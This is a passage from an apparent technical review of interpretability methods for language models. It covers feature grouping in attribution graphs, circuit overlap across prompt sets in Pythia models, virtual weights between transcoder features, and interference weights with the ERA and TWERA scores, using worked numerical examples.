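Friedman and Song also counted how often features recurred across 25 different edits, and frequent recurrence sometimes counted against a feature. One feature that promotes French tokens ranked near the top for four edits, all of them about French facts. Another ranked near the top for 12 unrelated edits, had no readable meaning, and appeared at the position where the editing method writes its change. They suspect that this second feature recurs because it tracks the editing procedure, and they advise readers to discount it.

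### Grouping nodes by role

Another way around the position problem is to compare features with one another inside each prompt, and only then average over prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do this with two lists for every feature on every prompt. One list records how much each input token contributed to the feature's activation. The other records how much the feature contributed to the score of each likely output token. For a pair of features on one prompt, let $u$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists and $v$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the pair on that prompt is the harmonic mean

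$$\frac{2uv}{u + v}.$$

If two features respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions, then $v = 0$ and their similarity is 0, however large $u$ is. An ordinary average of $u$ and $v$ would give a similarity above 0 because the inputs match. Arora and colleagues average these similarities over the prompts where both features appear, then use a clustering algorithm to sort the features into groups. They choose the number of groups by hand.

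The formula sets the similarity to zero for pairs of features that never appear together. A and B are such a pair when they are alternative routes to C. The clustering can still group them if both resemble some third feature, but there is no direct evidence for joining them, even if they do the same job.

Arora and colleagues tested the grouping on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. They used the model's own neurons as the units, though the method also works with other features. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had fully opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But the groups were not very distinct. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

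A language model then wrote descriptions of each group, and a second model predicted the group's scores from them. On average, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while predictions from human descriptions reached 0.78 and 0.65. All of these figures come from the prompts used to form the groups, so they measure how well ADAG summarizes a dataset, and the results could be worse on new prompts.

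Probe prompting starts from a single graph and uses extra prompts to work out what its features do. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) give an example from Gemma-2-2B, using the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". They label one feature "Say (capital)" because, on five further prompts about related concepts, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", each followed by the word "capital". On the original prompt, the feature was most active on "is", so that prompt alone could easily suggest that it detects the word "is".

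Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles. A feature may respond to one word, to a family of related words, or diffusely to a whole phrase, or it may promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a group. On the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features linked to one state, amplified those linked to another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. With the Dallas graph as the target, this worked for 40 of 49 source states. Groups made by hand for the Dallas graph worked for 38, and random features from the same layers worked for none. Over all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the success rate was 72.8%, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen to match the groups' total influence.

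Those rates count only the best result for each pair. The experimenters tried seven combinations of groups and, when the default amplification factor of 20 failed, searched for a better one. They treated the controls the same way, so the comparison is fair, but no single fixed intervention would succeed 72.8% of the time. An intervention this strong also shows only that the features can change the answer, not that the model normally relies on them.

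Birardi and Paulo tested the method on new prompts in two ways. In every swap, the amplified features came from the graph of a different prompt than the one the model was running on. They also developed their labelling rules on state capitals and then applied them unchanged to three other kinds of question. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors (0.0% with random features), 41.7% for company founders (7.6%) and 18.9% for painters' first names (1.1%). So the rules carried over to other two-step factual questions, though very unevenly.

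### When different circuits do the same thing

If two groups of prompts give different circuits, the model may use two mechanisms, or the search for circuits may have found two parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two possibilities.

The prompts come from a copying task. Each contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. Only the words change between prompts, so positions line up automatically. Four sets of prompts used words from four frequency ranges, from rare to very common in the training data, and a fifth set mixed the ranges.

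The experiment covered five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each set and model, each from a fresh sample of prompts, for a total of 75 circuits. Their search algorithm starts with every connection between attention heads and MLP blocks, patches them one at a time with values from a corrupted prompt, and deletes those whose patching hardly changes the output.

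The intersection of the five sets kept surprisingly little of the circuits' performance in the larger models:

| Model | Connections found in all five sets | Accuracy of the intersection, relative to a full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 74% | 71% |
| Pythia-160m | 51% | 67% |
| Pythia-410m | 36% | 53% |
| Pythia-1b | 39% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 27% | 14% |

Keeping the connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets worked far better than keeping only their intersection, and recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in the four larger models. A researcher who relied on the intersection would have concluded that the largest model has almost no common mechanism for copying.

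Word frequency explains little of the disagreement between circuits. Even when the samples came from the same frequency range, only 21–27% of the connections in Pythia-1.4b recurred in all three circuits. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many different sets of connections do the same job. Because the algorithm deletes connections one at a time, small differences between samples can determine which of several workable sets remains.

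Another possibility in the example of A, B and C is that both A and B can drive C on either prompt, and the search kept A one time and B the other. The union and the intersection would look the same as they do for alternative routes. A researcher can test for this by running prompt 2 through the circuit found on prompt 1.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran that kind of test across frequency ranges. They added the connections found for only one range to the intersection and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that range and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other ranges was 81–97% of the gain on the original one. In every model, the gain on the original range equals the entire gap between the intersection and the full circuit, so the added connections may have included more than those unique to one range. A separate test that didn't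 depend on the circuits replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another range. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time.

A transfer test is informative only if it shows no transfer when the mechanisms are separate. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that attention layers handled the copying and MLP layers handled the table lookup. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −6%. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

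The scoring method can hide how poor a merged circuit is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, even connections that the search deleted. With this method, the intersection for Pythia-1.4b gained 0.85 in accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked nearly complete.

The connections in this experiment run between whole heads and MLP blocks. At that level, the circuits for the two sentences Ge and colleagues studied would also have looked the same, even though the same heads used different features. The search also keeps or deletes a connection at all positions at once, so the circuits would still transfer perfectly if rare and common words used the same connection at different positions. A check found that the importance of positions differed slightly more between frequency ranges than between samples from one range, by 0.002 to 0.006 in cosine similarity.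 Bayat Makou and colleagues say that this check doesn't replace a search that treats positions separately.

The circuits were tested on prompts that the search had not used, and circuits from one frequency range were also tested on the other ranges. The merged circuit had an easier test because it drew on all five sets, so the 99% is for new prompts from those sets. A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave a similar result. Connections shared by at least three of five sets recovered nearly all of the accuracy, and the strict intersection did much worse.

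### What recurrence supports

Suppose an edge appears in the graphs of all 100 prompts in a random sample. If the edge were absent on a share $q$ of the prompts in the wider distribution, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^{100}$, which is below 5% when $q$ is larger than about 3%. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the edge is present on at least 97% of prompts from that distribution. To find out whether the edge matters, the researcher still has to remove it and check how the output changes.

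The calculation also assumes that the sample was drawn at random from the distribution the claim is about. Samples in this field often come from one sentence template with different names filled in. If the template always puts "Mary" after "and", the feature for the entity following "and" could appear in all 100 graphs. The claim that this feature helps the model find the right name would then be well supported for sentences like these but false for sentences that put "Mary" first. A thousand more prompts from the template would lower the 3% to about 0.3% without revealing the mechanism the model uses when "Mary" comes first.

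## Virtual weights: connections between features that do not depend on the prompt

A merged graph describes the prompts that went into it. But part of the connection between two features at the same token position is the same on every prompt. Researchers can calculate that part without running the model, from the vectors the transcoder learned for the two features alone.

### Deriving the weight

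Take a model with a separate transcoder for each MLP layer. Feature $s$ has the decoder vector $d_s$, and feature $t$, in a later layer, has the encoder vector $e_t$. The input to $t$ is the inner product of $e_t$ with the residual vector $x$ at its position. That vector is a sum of earlier outputs, and the transcoders rewrite each MLP output in it as a sum of decoder vectors plus an error. Leaving normalization aside for the moment,

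$$e_t \cdot x = \sum_s a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t) \;+\; \text{terms from the embedding, attention, errors and constants}.$$

The product in brackets is the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t.$$

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its virtual weight uses the sum of several decoders:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big) \cdot W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

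The sum stops before layer $\ell_t$ because $t$ reads the residual stream before that layer's MLP adds its output.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda built their method on this split in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, writing the contribution of $s$ to $t$ as an input-dependent activation, $a_s$, times an input-invariant weight, $d_s \cdot e_t$. Sparse autoencoders don't allow this split for a connection that passes through an MLP, because the effect of a feature before the MLP on a feature after it depends on the gradient through the MLP's neurons, which changes with the input. A transcoder replaces the neurons, so the connection no longer depends on that gradient.

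Their motivating example is a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one input might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames do the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when a Polish surname appears. Virtual weights help identify whether English surnames have the same effect, because a researcher can list every feature with a large weight into the later one. They don't show whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive, because that depends on all its other inputs.

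The factorization also works outside language, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies it to models of single-cell data. The paper calls the transcoder features themselves input-invariant, which is misleading because only the connections between features are fixed, while their activations change with the input.

### A worked example, with normalization

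Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions. Feature $s$ is in layer 1 of a CLT and has three decoder vectors: $(1, 0, 2)$ for layer 1, $(0, 1, -1)$ for layer 2 and $(5, 0, 0)$ for layer 3. Feature $t$ is in layer 3 and has the encoder vector $(1, 2, 1)$. Only the decoders for layers 1 and 2 count, and they add up to $(1, 1, 1)$, so

$$V_{st} = 1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 4.$$

The decoder for layer 3 is the longest of the three, but it has no effect on $t$.

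Without normalization, $s$ would contribute 8 to $t$ on a prompt where its activation is 2, and 2 on a prompt where its activation is 0.5. In a real transformer, the model first divides the residual vector by a number $n$ that measures the vector's overall size. The contribution is then $a_s V_{st} / n$:

| Prompt | $a_s$ | $V_{st}$ | $n$ | Contribution to $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
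| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If $t$ has a threshold of 1.5 and no other input, it is active only on prompt 1. The source is just as active on prompt 2 and the virtual weight is the same, but other contributions to the residual stream have made the vector larger.

All the features that feed $t$ at one position share the same $n$, so their relative contributions don't depend on it. Comparisons between targets in different layers are less reliable. Heimersheim and Turner found that the size of the residual vector grows exponentially with depth in several families of models, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their own 18-layer model. A virtual weight of 4 therefore usually delivers less input to a feature in a late layer than to one in an early layer.

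Researchers mostly deal with normalization by treating $n$ as a constant. Dunefsky and colleagues estimate it from the vector's length before and after normalization. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) freezes both the denominators and the attention patterns for each prompt, as attribution graphs do. The frozen values can become inaccurate when something in the model changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why their local replacement models often get the size of a perturbation's effect badly wrong even when they get its direction roughly right.

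### Three routes from one feature to another

A feature can also influence a later one through attention heads or by activating other features in between. Only the direct route has a single fixed weight for each pair of features.

| Route from $s$ to $t$ | Fixed after training | Varies with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the residual stream at one position | the virtual weight $V_{st}$ | $a_s$ and the denominator |
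| Through attention heads | the product of decoder, OV matrices and encoder | $a_s$, the denominators and the attention weights |
| Through other features | the fixed part of each step | all of the above, and which features in between are active |

To see how the features in between matter, add a feature $m$ in layer 2 to the example and ignore normalization again. Let $V_{sm} = 1$ and $V_{mt} = 3$, and let $m$ have a threshold of 1. When $a_s = 2$, $m$ has an activation of 2 and adds 6 to the input of $t$. When $a_s = 0.5$, $m$ is inactive and adds nothing. The direct contribution falls to a quarter, from 8 to 2, while the indirect one falls to zero. Another feature that suppresses $m$ would also remove the indirect contribution, without changing $V_{sm}$ or $V_{mt}$.

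Because the edges of an attribution graph also include the routes through attention, virtual weights alone give an incomplete picture even of single edges.

### Identifying features without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much a researcher can learn about a feature from its connections, using nine randomly chosen features in the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. In these "blind case studies", they tried to work out what each feature detects without looking at any text that activates it. They could still trace circuits on prompts whose text they could not see, and use any information from the weights.

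A feature's *de-embedding*, $W_E^\top e_t$, scores every token in the vocabulary by how much the token's embedding directly contributes to the feature. For one feature in the first layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects certain Eastern European surnames.

In the most detailed case, Dunefsky and colleagues took a hidden prompt on which feature 355 was strongly active and traced the features that contributed to it. On the current token, the main contributors were first-layer features with de-embeddings full of semicolons. One contributor on the previous token had a de-embedding of years such as 1973 and 1971, and another a few tokens earlier pointed to an opening bracket. A seventh-layer feature between them was harder to interpret, but its strongest virtual weights came from two first-layer features, one for Eastern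 European surnames and one for English surnames. From this, they guessed that feature 355 detects semicolons inside academic citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Many of the activating texts also had a comma before the year, which the circuit did not include. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether the comma mattered by comparing "(Leisman, 1976;" with "(Leisman 1976;". The feature's activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so the comma made little difference and the circuit was correct without it.

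The researchers counted five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One of the successes was a correct guess that a feature is largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they concluded that a feature detects "biology" as a subject of study, but it also detects chemistry, psychology and economics. In the other, they guessed phrases like "with a total estimated", but the feature depended on a broader local context. These results are encouraging given that the researchers couldn't see the text, though nine features is a small sample and they judged their own guesses. The studies also combined virtual weights with activations and attention patterns from particular prompts, so they don't show how well virtual weights would work alone.

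### Weights of the model or weights of its substitute

In another case study, the transcoders distinguished two uses of "caught" far less sharply than the model does. Feature 235 detects the word, and its activation is 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the two activations became 16.5 and 9.0. Virtual weights come from the transcoders' vectors, so even a perfect reading of them could miss most of this distinction.

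The gap may be smaller for some features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely resemble a single neuron of the original MLP in weights, activations and role in circuits. A feature counts as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. Most of the transcoders tested had a distinct cluster of such features. A virtual weight between two neuron features should have a counterpart in the model's own matrices, but with a similarity of only 0.6, the two values could still differ considerably.

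Training can also encourage a transcoder to match how the original layer reacts to small changes in its input, as well as the layer's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a method for this called Jacobian matching, which penalizes differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the layer.

### Comparing years in GPT-2 Small

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 Small compares years, the task that Goodfire later used to test a CLT. Starting from a single prompt, they found that the most important features were in MLP 10 and received their input through one attention head in layer 9. This agreed with what Hanna and colleagues had found by studying neurons.

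They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and picked the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most. They calculated each feature's fixed connections to first-layer features through that head by placing the head's OV matrix between the first-layer features' decoder and the MLP 10 feature's encoder. The strongest connections were to features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. This is unlikely to be chance, since only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The three features that varied most also fitted the task, since each had its strongest connections from starting years for which it promotes later years and suppresses earlier ones.

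To test how much these features matter, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the $k$ features that varied most, set the rest to zero, and did the same with MLP 10's neurons. The score was the total probability of years after the starting year minus the total probability of the other years, averaged over the 100 prompts. For $k$ below 24, the transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature lowered the score sharply because it promoted all years about equally, and removing it reversed the drop. Even so, the transcoder never matched the full model.

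This looks tidier than Goodfire's collection of narrow features, perhaps because the two groups chose features differently. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features by how much they varied over all 100 starting years, which favours features that help to tell years apart. Goodfire ranked them on 1711 alone. The two groups also used different transcoders, so we can't be sure that the ranking explains the difference.

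### The addition circuit

Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights to extend their account of 36+59 to other sums. They kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of their 10,000 addition prompts and examined the virtual weights among these features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they looked at the connections around the features from the 36+59 graph. For the 18-layer model, they published an interactive map of all 2,931 features that are prominent on these prompts.

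The features fall into three main roles. The last column below gives the number of the 10,000 prompts on which an exact version of each example would be active.

| Role | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Operand feature | the second number ends in 9 | 1,000 |
| Lookup-table feature | the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 | 100 |
| Sum feature | the sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| Sum feature | the sum ends in 95 | 100 |

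Real features are less exact, and many, such as one for sums near 92, have low precision. The cutoff of 10 would remove a feature that represented only the memorized sum 36+59, since it would be active on just one prompt.

Operand features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features, which feed more precise sum features and the output. "Ends in 5" features, for example, receive input from lookup-table features for 6+9, 7+8 and other digit pairs. The attribution graph for 36+59 couldn't show the connection from 7+8, because that lookup-table feature is inactive on that prompt. The virtual weights include this connection, so they support the prediction that the 7+8 feature will feed the "ends in 5" features on 37+58.

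The lookup-table features have to exist because of a constraint on what a feature can detect in one step. With attention patterns and normalization held fixed, the input to a feature at the "=" token is a constant plus one term from each number, $p(a) + q(b)$. It follows that

$$[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].$$

Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and is active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, because those two sums use the same four contributions. Their answers are 4 and 6, so no feature can detect a sum of exactly 5 directly from the two numbers. A lookup-table feature avoids the problem by detecting one combination of digits, and a sum feature can then collect the right combinations.

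Some features skip this last step and promote answers directly. The lookup-table feature for 6+9 promotes answers ending in 5, and low-precision features promote answers in the right range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers. Interventions on 36+59 are consistent with this. Suppressing features for the rough size of either number weakened the path for the approximate sum but did not affect the path for the final digit. Suppressing the 6+9 lookup features spread the model's answer over a range of about 5.

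Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "graph of heuristics", which seems to favour the "bag of heuristics" account over the "Clock", but they also see the features for rough size and final digit as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock's separate calculations. Features for sums that start with 9 or 95 don't fit a periodic description, however. They also note that a CLT may not divide up the computation in the simplest way. Because a CLT must describe everything with sparsely active features, it would probably break up even a smooth helix into many narrow pieces. The addition circuit is therefore only weak evidence against the Clock, though it is good evidence about how the pieces connect.

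### Why the restriction helped, and what it cost

Outside such a narrow domain, many of the largest virtual weights connect unrelated features, a problem called interference. Restricting the domain removes most of these pairs. A CLT with 10 million features has about 50 trillion feature pairs, while 2,931 features form about 4.3 million.

The restriction also makes the remaining connections easier to judge, because a researcher can compare two features' activity plots to see whether a connection between them makes sense. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections interpretable by this standard, though they don't give a count.

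The circuit, however, covers much less than "any input". The weights apply to every input, but the features were selected using activations from 10,000 prompts in one format. The circuit may lack features that the model needs for three-digit numbers or for sums written in words, and it doesn't show what its own features do in ordinary text. It also leaves out how information about the two numbers reaches the "=" token, because that happens through attention. In the terms used earlier, this is a claim about a distribution, and the distribution is unusually well defined.

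Few other domains allow this. Ameisen and colleagues mention one further success, from the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), where virtual weights connected features for specific kinds of harm to features for harmful requests. They mostly found connections across all contexts "rather difficult to understand".

### Describing features from their weights

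Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to cover all features without choosing a domain. They assume that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others, and that such connections tend to hold across contexts. Their method, WeightLens, works through the layers from first to last and describes each feature in three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token, and keep the tokens with unusually high scores. "Unusually high" means at least 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2, and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
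2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. Keep those more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, and add the tokens that describe those features to the list.
3. Run each token on the list through the model by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The method doesn't need a dataset or a language model to write the descriptions. It does need to run the model being studied, so it doesn't rely on the weights alone. The last step also assumes that a token with strong support from the weights should activate the feature in any context, or with no context.

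WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored the descriptions with an automated test on about 250 features per layer. When a language model used the descriptions to write text that should activate the feature, WeightLens descriptions worked at least as well as standard ones. They scored worse on a check of whether the feature is active only on text that fits the description, probably because many features also depend on context. Descriptions were rarest in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. The standard methods also tended to produce poor descriptions of the features that WeightLens couldn't describe.

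There is less evidence that strong connections hold across contexts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the virtual weights of one Gemma feature, which detects the word "all", with an attribution graph for "The team completed all". Two of its strongest virtual weights, from features in layers 16 and 18, also appeared as strong edges in the graph. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the same connections in every context. The feature's strongest direct connections to tokens were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it.

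The assumption fails for a feature in layer 21. This feature is mainly active on mentions of insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Other strong connections come from features that are active on both related and unrelated tokens. Size alone therefore doesn't separate real connections from accidental ones, so the method needs its third step.

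That step can also wrongly discard a word. A layer-3 feature is active on Python code that draws graphs with the matplotlib library, and it has a strong connection from a feature for words like "plots" and "plotted". This connection looks sensible, but WeightLens discards "plots" because the word doesn't activate the layer-3 feature by itself. It keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature by itself and is common in the texts where the feature is most active. A researcher would have to run the model on plotting code to find out whether the connection from "plots" matters there.

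## Interference: why large connections may do nothing

The strong connection from the FAQ feature to the insect feature may be an *interference weight*, a virtual weight that exists only because features share a small space and that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suspect in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that such weights are the main obstacle to explaining models globally. Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid them.

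### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose a network has to store three features in it, each as a vector of length 1. The most even arrangement spaces them 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad u_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

The inner product of any two of these is $-\tfrac12$. Other arrangements can bring one pair closer to perpendicular, but only by making another pair overlap more. For $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, the average squared inner product between different vectors is at least

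$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

With three vectors in a plane this gives $\tfrac14$, which the arrangement above achieves exactly. With 4,096 vectors in 256 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least about 0.06. That is small, but each vector can overlap with 4,095 others.

Now suppose the network should pass each feature on to its own copy in a later layer, and the copies read the plane along the same three vectors. The virtual weights are

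$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the diagonal entries are intended. If feature 1 is active alone, with activation 1, the copies receive 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. Copies with a threshold of zero output zero for negative inputs, so the interference has no effect. If features 1 and 2 both have activation 1, the copies receive $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, so interference halves both signals. Whether the matrix's unwanted entries matter therefore depends on which features occur together, and the weights don't contain that information.

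Shrinking a connection between features that never occur together does little to lower the training loss. Olah and colleagues trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within a set, and some were very large and negative.

Chris Olah had described the effect on weights in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), under the name "weight superposition". Take an intended weight of 1 from source $i$ to target $j$, and let $u$ and $v$ be the vectors that store the sources and the targets. Once the network has squeezed this weight into the small space, the connection from any source $k$ to any target $l$ has the strength

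$$(u_i \cdot u_k)(v_j \cdot v_l).$$

If three sources share one plane and three targets share another, spaced as above, an intended weight of 1 from source 1 to target 1 also produces a weight of $-\tfrac12$ from source 2 to target 1 and $\tfrac14$ from source 2 to target 3. All nine weights between the sources and targets are nonzero, though only one was intended. Olah noted that weights can also reinforce one another, whereas overlap between features always seems harmful. In this example, adding intended weights of 1 from source 2 to target 2 and from source 3 to target 3 raises the weight from source 1 to target 1 from 1 to 1.5.

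### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues studied the problem in a network that tries to rebuild its input after squeezing it through a narrow space:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

The input has 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and the space has 20 dimensions. The matrix $U = W^\top W$ holds the virtual weights. The intended circuit is known, since each feature should connect only to itself. The paper considers two definitions of interference in this network.

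By the *ideal-weight definition*, an observed weight is a sum, $U_{ij} = U^*_{ij} + I_{ij}$. The ideal weight $U^*_{ij}$ is roughly what training would have produced if it could have set every connection separately, and $I_{ij}$ is the interference. By the *loss definition*, a researcher removes one virtual weight and measures the change in the network's loss, the error that training minimizes:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(U \text{ with } U_{ij} = 0) - L(U).$$

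If the loss rises, the weight is real. If it falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

The definitions can disagree. If an observed weight is 0.7 and its ideal value is 1, the weight contains interference of $-0.3$ by the ideal-weight definition, but it is a real weight by the loss definition because the network does worse without it. The loss definition sorts whole weights into two classes, which is more convenient for someone who wants to delete the interference weights and read the rest.

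The toy network also suggested a way to recognize interference. Olah and colleagues trained it twice from different random starting points and compared the two sets of weights. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights of one network were unrelated to those of the other. After longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared the connections from features to logits in two one-layer language models.

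In this simple network, a researcher could find most of the real weights by size. In the language models, real and interfering weights overlapped in size. For example, a feature for base64 text, an encoding of data as letters and digits, had real and interfering connections of similar strength. To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the simple copying circuit with a random one, $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, and squeezed 128 features into 16 dimensions. The overlap appeared, but only if they stopped training early.

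They also considered recovering the real weights with compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. Each measurement must be a weighted sum of the original numbers, and a small example casts doubt on whether a network's weights meet this requirement. Suppose a network has to double two features that it stores in a single dimension, one as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. Adding up the two intended weights gives $2 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot (-1) \cdot (-1) = 4$, but the correct weight is 2, which both features can share because it doubles positive and negative numbers alike.

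Olah and colleagues present all this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. They are also unsure how much interference matters for safety. One hypothesis is that it contributes to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, so researchers who study those can't ignore interference. They think it's probably safe to ignore interference when studying what a model is trying to do, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

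Applying either definition to every connection in a large transcoder would take too much compute, because there are trillions of connections. Researchers therefore need a score that tracks the loss definition but takes little compute.

### Weighting connections by how often the model uses them

Ameisen and colleagues proposed to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

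$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st},$$

where the average runs over many tokens. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is what a researcher would get by building attribution graphs for all these tokens and averaging the direct part of the edge.

Weak activations of a feature often have little to do with its main meaning. The *target-weighted* form, TWERA, therefore gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

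$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

Take 100 tokens and a target that is active on 10 of them, each time with activation 2. Four sources have the following connections to it:

| Source | $V_{st}$ | Activation when active | Tokens where active | Of these, with target active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
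| Related | 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 8 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Suppressor | −5 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active | 0.02 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

Sorting by virtual weight $V_{st}$ ranks the unrelated source first. ERA and TWERA give that source a score of zero because it and the target are never active together. Both rank the related source first, although its virtual weight is ten times smaller.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same kind of improvement in their 18-layer model. One feature promotes the names of games, and many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. When they sorted by TWERA instead, another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. They also took 1,000 features and counted which connections had both ends active at least once in about 150 million tokens. Even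 among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share of connections never had both ends active. The count suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because these weights may still matter on some token outside the sample.

They also raised two objections to TWERA. One is that some of the highest scores belong to extremely small virtual weights, as with the always-active source in the table. That score is correct, since a weight of 0.02 and an activation of 50 do deliver an input of 1. But the ranking then reflects mainly how active the source is, which depends on the distribution of text, so another distribution could give another ranking.

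The other, more serious objection is that strong inhibition can produce a low score. Suppose the suppressor in the table keeps the target inactive on those 30 tokens. The more reliably it does so, the fewer tokens both features are active on, and a perfect suppressor scores exactly zero, like the unrelated source. Discarding low-scoring connections would delete its connection to the target, and could also delete the connections that inhibit the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

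### Every connection in a one-layer transformer

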